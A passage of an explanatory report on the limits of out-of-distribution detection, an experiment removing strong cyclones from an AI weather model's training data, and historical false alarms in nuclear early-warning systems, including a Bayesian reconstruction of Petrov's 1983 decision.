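The gap can be much wider. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a method that uses a model linking pictures with text. With 100 categories of small pictures as the familiar data, the method accepted 60% of images from a similar collection as familiar, but only 0.01% of handwritten digits. Distance doesn't always help. *AOE* (2026) reports that, for a standard network trained on the same 100 categories, a flag based on softmax confidence accepted 55% of nearby images and 59% of distant ones.

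No method is best everywhere. For an older network and images very unlike its training data, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that softmax accepted an average of 51% of the images, energy 38% and Mahalanobis distance 63%. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which tested 21 methods, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best for every network. That benchmark is also much harder, and even the best combination of method and network accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images.

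Some errors in older results came from the test sets. When *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cleaned 11 older sets, the average acceptance rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. All these figures come from ordinary photographs, so the rates for infrared or radar signals could be higher or lower.

### What familiar data cannot teach

Better methods may lower these error rates, but no method can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* for algorithms that learn only from familiar examples. To succeed, an algorithm must get closer, as it sees more examples, to the lowest error that any of its available rules could achieve, whatever unfamiliar inputs later arrive.

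No algorithm can meet this standard if unfamiliar inputs may overlap with familiar ones. Suppose routine rocket tests produce a heat pattern that a new weapon could also produce. The training examples include only the rocket tests, so they would be identical whether or not the weapon produced the same pattern. The algorithm therefore cannot learn from them whether it should flag the pattern.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detector can't be guaranteed to learn to separate them if its rules have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many different inputs. Such rules are not flexible enough to draw every boundary that might separate the two groups.

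An algorithm has a better chance of detecting unfamiliar inputs when the range of possibilities is narrower. If there are only finitely many kinds of familiar data, it can succeed when a single rule is close to the best possible both on that data and on every unfamiliar input that could occur. According to Fang and colleagues, this condition is more likely to hold when the unfamiliar inputs are images that differ clearly from the training images in both subject and style. They conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work in all situations.

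Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since OOD detection methods work reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to depend on the case. This is less reassuring for designers of a warning system, who would not know which case they were in or whether they had enough data.

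### The flag has a threshold too

A familiarity flag is another detector with a score and a threshold. If it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and all of the 6,500 potential missile events that Space Force crews track each month are ordinary, it will wrongly flag 325 of them, or about 11 a day.

Suppose one additional event each month is unfamiliar, and the flag catches 55% of such events, as the softmax method did on NINCO. Then only about one flag in 590 would be correct. Accepting 99.9% of ordinary inputs would cut false flags to six or seven a month, but the flag would also miss more unfamiliar events. The miss rate would rise from 9% to 54% if the familiarity scores followed the two curves of the earlier sensor. A miss rate measured on one collection of unusual inputs may not apply to another.

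### The dilemma of the unfamiliar attack

A large nuclear attack would be unfamiliar to an early-warning system. A rule that treated unfamiliar inputs as false would therefore dismiss the attack the system exists to detect, even though distrusting such inputs makes sense for many automated systems. The rule would still perform very well on past data, as would any rule that silences past false alarms.

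A detector that treated unfamiliar inputs as hostile would raise false alarms like those caused by the rising moon in 1960 and by sunlight in 1983.

Bayes' rule gives an answer between these extremes. Suppose a flag covers each day's sensor data as a whole and goes off in every large attack and on one quiet day a year. Its likelihood ratio is 365. Under the assumed 1% yearly chance of attack, a flag on an ordinary day raises that day's probability of attack from 1 in 36,500 to about 1%. That could justify some early steps, but not a launch.

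On a crisis day with a 1% chance of attack, the same flag would raise the probability to 79%. If unusual exercises and troop movements set it off on one quiet day in ten, it would raise the probability to only 9%. A flag that goes off 11 times on an ordinary day provides almost no evidence.

The result also depends on what the flag checks. In an attack by hundreds of known missiles, each track might look like an ordinary test launch, so a flag that checked one track at a time could fail to go off. A flag that checked all the tracks together would probably go off because of the number of launches, but it would also go off if a computer fault created hundreds of realistic tracks.

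### What tests and simulations can supply

Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, notes that older ballistic missiles have extensive launch records, but newer missiles may require simulation. He expects much of the training data for warning software to be artificial.

Test launches can show how hot an engine burns, how a missile accelerates and what its track looks like on radar. They usually involve one missile or a few, like the four missiles the Soviet Union launched in March 1980. They can't show how satellites, radars and communication links would perform together during hundreds of launches, or while an enemy was jamming or attacking those systems.

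Engineers can simulate hundreds of missiles together and vary the weather, the launch sites and the failures of individual sensors. They can check each simulated flight against the laws of motion and records of real tests, but they have no similar check for the attacker's plan. The simulation will also leave out any tactic or natural effect its designers did not think of.

Training on simulated attacks also changes which inputs count as familiar. The detector would no longer flag a real attack or a false signal as unfamiliar if it resembled the simulated attacks, so the flag would not help tell the two apart.

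A system trained only on small events might still recognise much larger ones. Researchers can test this in fields that have records of large events by removing those events from the training data and checking how the system handles them.

### An experiment with missing cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather, on artificial gray swans. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers created theirs by removing strong storms from the model's training data.

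They started with global weather data from 1979 to 2015 and made five training sets:

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Samples with tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly storms of Category 3 to 5 |
| Random removal | The same number of samples, but none with strong cyclones |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in that region |
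| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in that region |

Removing strong cyclones worldwide took out 25% of the data. The random set tested whether less data alone would make the forecasts worse. The researchers trained five models on each set, 25 in all. They tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that they classed as Category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting conditions, producing 5,100 forecasts for each training set.

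Models trained on the full or randomly reduced data forecast the storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. Models trained without strong cyclones failed: their forecasts barely went below 980 hPa, and when they started from an already strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the full and random versions fell below 970 hPa, while every forecast from the version without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

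Sun and colleagues call these false negatives the worst type of error for critical decisions. The models predicted a much less dangerous storm, and nothing in the forecasts indicated a problem. Standard accuracy measures didn't reveal it either, because all three versions forecast ordinary weather and weaker cyclones about equally well.

The models did generalise in some ways. Those trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' paths about as well as the model trained on all the data. Paths depend mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Models whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean region also predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the one trained on all the data.

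Similar pressures alone were not enough for this transfer. All the training sets contained storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those storms form through different physical processes and did not help the models forecast tropical ones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same kind of transfer between regions for Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. GraphCast, another AI model, predicted that rainfall well, according to Zhang and colleagues.

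Zhang and colleagues' own study covered far more events, including 162,751 local heat records in 2020. Most of the AI models they tested forecast temperature more accurately on average than a leading physics-based model, but the physics-based model did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record.

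Newer AI models forecast cyclones better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one of them, FGN, predicted storm locations better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a model trained partly on a database of past cyclones gave, on average, at least one more day's warning of a storm's path, strength and size than leading operational models. Neither study repeated the test with strong cyclones removed from the training data.

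Sun and colleagues suggest filling the gap in the training data with strong storms generated by physics-based models. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) propose another way to create the missing examples. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model and produced a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower.

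Weather researchers can check such storms against the physics of the atmosphere. Missile engineers can check a rocket's flight against physics too, but not an enemy's decisions. For missile warning, the closest equivalent to strong cyclones from another ocean may be large salvos of conventional missiles in regional wars. These could give a detector real tracks of many missiles at once, but they may differ from a nuclear attack in range, missile type and interference with the sensors.

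## What caused the recorded false alarms of nuclear attack?

Between 1960 and 1995, the rising moon, a simulated attack, a faulty chip and a research rocket all set off alarms in nuclear warning systems whose designers had not expected such inputs. Declassified histories and reports to Congress cover the three American cases in detail, but there is much less evidence on the Russian case, which involved the rocket.

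### The moon over Thule, October 1960

The American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, began initial operation at the end of September 1960. It had four scanning radars, each with two wide, flat beams called fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan, then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path and where it would land.

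On 5 October the moon rose into the lower fan of radar beams. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study of the radar network for the Air Force command that ran it, says the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time. The radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon is more than 80 times as far away. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. The computer probably matched the echo with a later pulse and calculated too short a distance.

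NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. The object also took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one, far longer than a missile would need. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, mentions echoes in only one fan. It also reports no predicted impact points, and adds that Strategic Air Command judged the alarm false too. Neither history records how long it took to reach these judgements.

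Popular accounts are more dramatic, and they disagree. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper article published a little over a year later, puts the number of reported missiles at one. A television re-creation that Time reviewed showed more than a hundred objects. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap", with bombers waiting on runways. The declassified histories support a calmer version, but both were studies for the military, which had some reason to prefer it.

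Neither history includes the claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Borning published it in 1987, and Wright repeated it without a source in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). A popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, says that level five, the top alarm level, meant near-certainty that the radar had found a missile. Someone may therefore have converted the alarm level into a percentage, but no document confirms this.

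On that reading, the figure measured how well the echoes met the computer's conditions for a missile, not how likely an attack was. Ray does give one percentage, a planned 99% chance of detecting a missile raid, but that also differs from the chance that an alarm is real. The station had been operating for less than a week, so nobody could have checked either figure against a record of alarms.

In 1957, the Air Force had required the network to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. According to Wright, nobody had considered the moon. The original plan also included tracking radars at Thule, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit delayed them. Construction of the first began in the month of the moon alarm and finished in July 1961.

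Engineers soon found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. Then test equipment and vehicles near the antennas caused more false reports. After engineers fixed those problems, satellites and their debris set off alarms in both radar fans. Each repair removed one source of false alarms, and operators discovered the next one only by running the system.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

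On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres showed a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern matched an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

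The data looked real because they came from a test scenario designed to simulate an attack. GAO found that the scenario had accidentally entered the live warning computers. The simulation software was testing the computers when its output somehow reached the regular warning display. The National Security Archive says newspapers distorted the event when they reported that a member of NORAD's staff had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

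Such data would pass any check on whether an attack looked plausible. The agreement between the four command centres was not further evidence of an attack, because they were all showing the same false data. The sensors contradicted that data. Satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the National Security Archive says NORAD reached its conclusion after eight.

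By then, officers had convened a threat assessment conference, bomber crews had gone to their aircraft and missile crews were on heightened alert. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defense secretary aboard.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter five days later that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that no top American leader had heard of the warning at the time. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, disliked that wording. He also wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

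NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. It began limited operation in late September 1980, almost eleven months after the alarm. GAO expected the centre to prevent another failure of the same type.

### A chip that wrote twos, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980 a chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so different command posts received different numbers.

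At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, as his instructions required. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

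Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things.

The duty officer at the Pentagon still convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference normally included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The National Security Archive calls the reasons for the flight mysterious, but Hart and Goldwater attribute it to the conference procedure.

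NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the false numbers returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. In a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), an aide wrote that this alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. That supports the senators' count of four such conferences in eighteen months rather than GAO's five.

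Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and nobody reproduced the fault in the chip on its own. The diagnosis still fits the pattern of twos well.

Some of the causes were design choices. Line checks looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero, so one wrong digit was enough to turn a check into a warning. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending. Afterwards it changed the format of the line checks, added software to compare each outgoing message with its source, and installed a display of outgoing messages. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release all warning messages from then on.

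The June fault may also explain one of the best-known stories about these alarms. In a 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates described a 3 a.m. call from Colonel Odom to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom first reported 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

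The National Security Archive dated this call to November 1979 in a 2012 article, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the alarm that day began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and a fault that replaces zeros with twos can produce 2,200. Even if the call came in June, at least one detail of Gates's second-hand account would be wrong, because that fault cannot produce 250.

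### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar correctly detected the rocket, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could be the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind its radars before a larger strike.

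Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, so the evidence against an attack was the rocket's path north over the sea. In a 1997 *Scientific American* article, *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote that the separation of the rocket's stages briefly looked like several missiles. They wrote that officers needed about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for a response.

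Accounts disagree about how far the alarm escalated. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Blair and colleagues wrote that he had conferred with his advisers by telephone. Sceptics in Russia thought he was boasting to distract attention from the war in Chechnya. No Russian log or official investigation comparable to the American reports appears to be public.

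It is therefore fairly certain that the radar raised an alarm and that senior officers assessed it. Yeltsin's statement is evidence that the alarm reached him, but it doesn't show that he came close to ordering a launch. The briefcase connects the president with military leaders and can transmit his authorisation, so its activation may have led only to a consultation.

The problem was how the notification was passed on inside Russia. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange early-warning data and launch notices through a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

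### Would a higher threshold have helped?

The four incidents had different causes, and a higher threshold would have been little use against most of them.

| Incident | Kind of cause | Effect of a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Unfamiliar natural source | None, because the alarm was already at the highest level |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Valid-looking data in the wrong context | None, because a realistic simulation scores as high as a real attack |
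| Faulty chip, 1980 | Corrupted data | Small. It could block a report of 2 missiles but not one of 200 |
| Research rocket, 1995 | Real launch that was harmless | Possible, but it could also block a real attack by one missile |

Raising a threshold removes false alarms that only just cross it, and none of the first three was of that kind. The chip failed after the computers had finished analysing the sensor data, so a stricter threshold for the sensors would have made no difference. The more convincing the simulated attack in 1979 was, the more easily it would have passed the threshold.

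The useful checks were checks on where the data came from. Comparing an outgoing message with its source would catch a faulty chip, and running tests on separate computers keeps simulations off live screens. If the launch notice had reached the right people, they would have known what the Norwegian rocket was. Strategic Air Command followed the same principle in its new instruction to compare two sources of data before alerting the crews.

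Only the rocket case involved a direct trade-off. A rule that ignored single missiles would have avoided the alarm if the radar had kept showing one object, but it would have left Russia open to the attack its officers feared. The four Soviet training missiles of March 1980 posed a similar problem for the American system.

American commanders still accept the risk of false warnings about attacks within a region to gain time to alert forces. The Nautilus Institute (2026) summarises a redacted Strategic Command instruction on missile warning that describes this doctrine as "assured" warning.

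### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. In his reports to Carter, Brown called the situation very serious and expected more false alerts, but he too saw "no chance" that they would lead to irretrievable action.

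In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, evidence against the alarms arrived within minutes because of how the system was built. The satellites and the newer radars for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts, including NORAD, which separately sent its own analysis to the other three. Officers could therefore see that the sensors were detecting no attack while the processed messages showed one. No alarm led to a missile attack conference.

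GAO was less reassuring than the senators. In 1981 it wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two disagreed partly about what counts as a failure, since the senators were judging how close the country came to nuclear war, whereas GAO's words also cover diplomatic trouble and unnecessary alerts. GAO did not estimate the chance of a launch.

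Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, thinks officers might have reacted more strongly if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. If tests had been under way in June 1980, the sensors would have detected real launches, and the officers would have lost their clearest evidence that the numbers were false.

The faults also happened to be easy to recognise in some ways. The chip sent different numbers to different places. If it had sent the same believable number to every command post, two of the officers' three reasons for doubt would have disappeared. In the Today I Found Out account of the 1960 false alarm, NORAD's deputy commander reasoned that the Soviet Union would not attack while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in the United States. Neither declassified history mentions this story. If it is true, part of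 the reassurance depended on the timing of Khrushchev's visit.

Sagan also argues that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and neglected weaknesses in the design. The 1980 repairs are partial evidence against this, since NORAD changed the message format and added checks as well as replacing parts. But those repairs dealt with known faults, and GAO was still reporting new false events in 1985, though without evidence that any had come close to a launch.

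A false alarm can also be dangerous even if nobody who receives it decides to attack. After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and alert their own forces in response. An unnamed American official would not rule out such a chain reaction and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The sensor data that reassured American officers would not have helped Soviet officers understand why American bombers were starting their engines.

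Correctly judging an alarm to be false can prevent a mistaken response but make officers more likely to mishandle a real attack that follows. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after the command posts had decided that the data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began after a burst of false data. Nobody can answer that from experience, because no real attack has followed a false alarm.

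Four safe outcomes are too few to settle the dispute. Suppose each incident had the same, independent chance of ending in a mistaken launch. All four would end safely 96% of the time if that chance was 1%, and 41% of the time if it was 20%. By the method used earlier for error-free trials, four safe outcomes rule out only chances above about 53%. Adding the Soviet alarm of September 1983 lowers that limit to 45%. The case for the safeguards therefore has to rest on how each alarm was resolved, and the evidence about the American ones is fairly good.

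Secrecy makes the record less representative. The November 1979 alarm leaked quickly, and the alerts of 3 and 6 June 1980 have been public for decades. But the false alert of 28 May 1980 did not become public until 2012, and the National Security Archive posted its records of Odom's October 1979 call only in 2022. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures.

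Alarms that put aircraft in the air are hard to hide, so the known American false alarms may be more serious than the typical one. They could also be less serious, if officials withheld the incidents that reflected worst on them. The public record is less complete for the Soviet Union and Russia, where no legislature or public records law forced the military to explain its false alarms.

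## Would a fixed rule have passed on the alarm that Petrov dismissed?

The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that there were none. The evidence for the alarm itself is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that it nearly led to a launch. Petrov also had better reasons for doubt than instinct, although popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war by trusting his instincts over a machine.

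### Sunlight over Montana

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye", and used infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. American warning satellites look down on the whole surface of the Earth, whereas the Soviet ones looked at its edge to reduce the chance that something natural would resemble a missile, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. At that shallow angle, sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of it.

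That night the satellite Cosmos 1382 was monitoring the American missile fields from a height of almost 32,000 km. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field for land-based missiles, would have reached the sun when the alarm sounded.

They think there were high clouds above the base. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light. The designers had chosen the viewing angle to suppress sunlight, but under these conditions it made the sunlight much stronger. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported one launch after another.

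Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a Soviet commission reportedly reached a similar but less specific conclusion, that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. This was Oko's first autumn equinox since the Soviet military formally accepted it for service in December 1982. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, which also fits the explanation.

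### What Petrov saw and did

Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch", with the alert's reliability given as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

Petrov's instructions were to base his decision on the computer's readouts. No rule set how long he could think, but he knew that every second of delay left the leadership less time. His crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. The visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Other operators told him they had registered no missiles, but under the protocol they were only a support service.

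Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

Podvig lists several reasons for Petrov's decision to dismiss the alarm. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. The strength of the alert made him suspicious, because he doubted that a real target could have passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks under those conditions.

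Petrov was unusually well placed to judge the software. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, and the system had entered service before it was fully ready. Even so, he was "only 50/50" sure, he recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

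### Did he stop a launch?

Historians of Soviet false alarms depend on interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories, one of which dates this alarm to July 1983. Most of what is known about events in the bunker comes from Petrov, though Podvig sees no reason to doubt him.

The most common error in later accounts is that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. The BBC article opens with that version, although it later describes his call to headquarters. Podvig concludes that the computer probably sent the alarm automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed. Forden and colleagues had already thought this possible, because Petrov remembered officers calling him for more information. If so, a fixed rule did pass on the alarm that night, and Petrov controlled only the assessment that went with it.

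According to the BBC, a Soviet retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack. Podvig disagrees in his 2025 paper and in an earlier article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). The higher command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would still have assessed the alarm. At that point, the leadership could at most have issued a "preliminary command", which would have allowed a launch order to reach the missiles but was not itself an order to launch. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

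Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. One document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Earlier false alarms support his view. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The program showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, the system treated an American missile track that operators used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm triggered the retaliatory launch procedure.

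Bruce Blair, by contrast, believed that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Some evidence supports him. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning, though he thinks it would have been extremely risky. In an earlier history, Podvig (1994) wrote that the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, which made the satellites more important than planners had intended.

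Podvig's case is stronger because it rests on known procedures and on how the leadership treated other false alarms. But procedures don't show how frightened leaders would have behaved, and he too says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

### The odds that night

Ramirez claims that "by any formal metric" it was irrational for Petrov to trust a gut feeling over sensor data. Bayes' rule is a formal method that can test this claim.

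The calculation needs three numbers, all of them assumptions:

- **Prior odds of 1 to 1,000.** This is the chance of an American attack that night, before any alarm. It is high even for a tense autumn, because a year of such days would bring a 31% chance of war.
- **A likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the satellite alarm.** This is about the same as for the detector in the earlier worked example.
- **A factor of 1/100 for the size of the attack.** Suppose half of all false alarms would show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 200 would. A report of five missiles is then 100 times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack.

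The posterior odds are

1/1,000 × 1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,

which is a probability of about 1%.

Any threshold on the satellite's confidence alone would have passed the alarm on as a real attack, because the alert was already at the highest level. A rule that confirmed an attack only when the posterior probability was above 50% would have rejected the alarm by a wide margin. The system could still have reported a 1% chance of attack to senior officers.

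Without the attack-size factor, the calculation gives even odds. That matches Petrov's "50/50", but probably by coincidence, because he did consider the attack's size. On these assumptions, he took the alarm too seriously, if anything.

Petrov's decision was also defensible given his own estimate of a 50% chance of attack. At those odds, under the expected-cost rule, he should have confirmed the attack only if wrongly dismissing a real one would do more harm than wrongly confirming a false one. On Podvig's account, Soviet procedures allowed retaliation without relying on the satellites, which greatly reduced the harm from a wrong dismissal. The same procedures also limited the harm from a wrong confirmation, but it could still have contributed to starting a war.

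Ramirez's claim is therefore wrong. Petrov's decision looks irrational only to someone who treats the displayed reliability as the probability of an attack. He broke the rule that he should rely on the computer, but that shows a fault in the rule. He need not have done the calculation in his head, but the reasons he gave correspond to its terms, so he had more to go on than a gut feeling.

### When the verdict flips

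The 1% depends on three uncertain numbers. The table shows the effect of changing them.

| Change | Prior odds | Satellite likelihood ratio | Attack-size factor | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/100 | 1% |
| Ordinary day | 1 to 36,500 | 1,000 | 1/100 | 0.03% |
| Less reliable satellites | 1 to 1,000 | 300 | 1/100 | 0.3% |
| Closer to war | 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 1/100 | 9% |
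| Small first strike plausible | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/5 | 17% |
| Closer to war, and small first strike plausible | 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 1/5 | 67% |
| Much more reliable satellites | 1 to 1,000 | 100,000 | 1/100 | 50% |
| Size of attack ignored | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |

Making any one of the three numbers ten times more favourable to a real attack raises the probability only to 9%, and doing so for two of them raises it to 50%. To reach a launch threshold of 99%, the combined odds would have to be almost 10,000 times higher than in the first row.

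The row with less reliable satellites may be the most accurate. Oko had been in official service for about nine months, and if this was its only false report of a missile strike, the rate was roughly one in 300 days. That estimate rests on a single event, and Podvig writes that false alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity.

### Objections to the reconstruction

Anyone choosing these numbers today knows that the alarm was false, so it is easy to choose ones that vindicate Petrov. The fairest safeguard is to use only what an officer could have known the day before. By then, Petrov believed that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, and he knew that the system was unreliable. He could not have known about the clouds, and the calculation leaves them out. But no data existed for the size factor in 1983, and none exists now. The reconstruction shows that Petrov's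 doubt was reasonable, but an equally careful officer could have chosen the numbers in the 67% row and confirmed the attack.

The size factor is the easiest of the three to dispute, because a small strike on the leadership was a real possibility. Soviet planners worried about such a strike, and Podvig describes the backup command posts and the Perimeter system as ways to survive one. If one real attack in ten began with a handful of missiles, the factor would be 1/5. If half did, the number of missiles would give no information.

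Still, five missiles from Montana would have been an odd way to kill the Soviet leadership, because missiles from submarines near the coast could have arrived much sooner. Five launches might also have been the start of a larger attack, so the factor should have been weaker when the first reports came in. It would have become stronger with each minute that passed without more launches.

A richer rule can also fail in ways its authors did not foresee. Suppose a report of hundreds of missiles favours a real attack by 100 to 1. If the same rule had received the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979, with the same prior odds and sensor ratio, it would have given

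1/1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 100,

or a 99% chance of attack, enough to meet the earlier launch threshold. The rule works for Petrov's alarm because the fault happened to produce few missiles.

A fixed rule could also have given the five reports too much weight. If its designers had treated each launch as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the rule would have put the odds of a real attack at a trillion to one, even though all five reports had the same cause, sunlight reaching one satellite. Petrov did not know the cause either, but he could still suspect a fault.

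Another officer might have trusted the computer, and Petrov himself might have done so on another night if his estimate really was 50/50. He said he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, trained to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack. An earlier incident suggests he may have underestimated them. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one centre obeyed, while the others recognised the mistake. The comparison is loose because those officers had a different job and were not looking at a report of incoming missiles.

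### Language models in simulated crises

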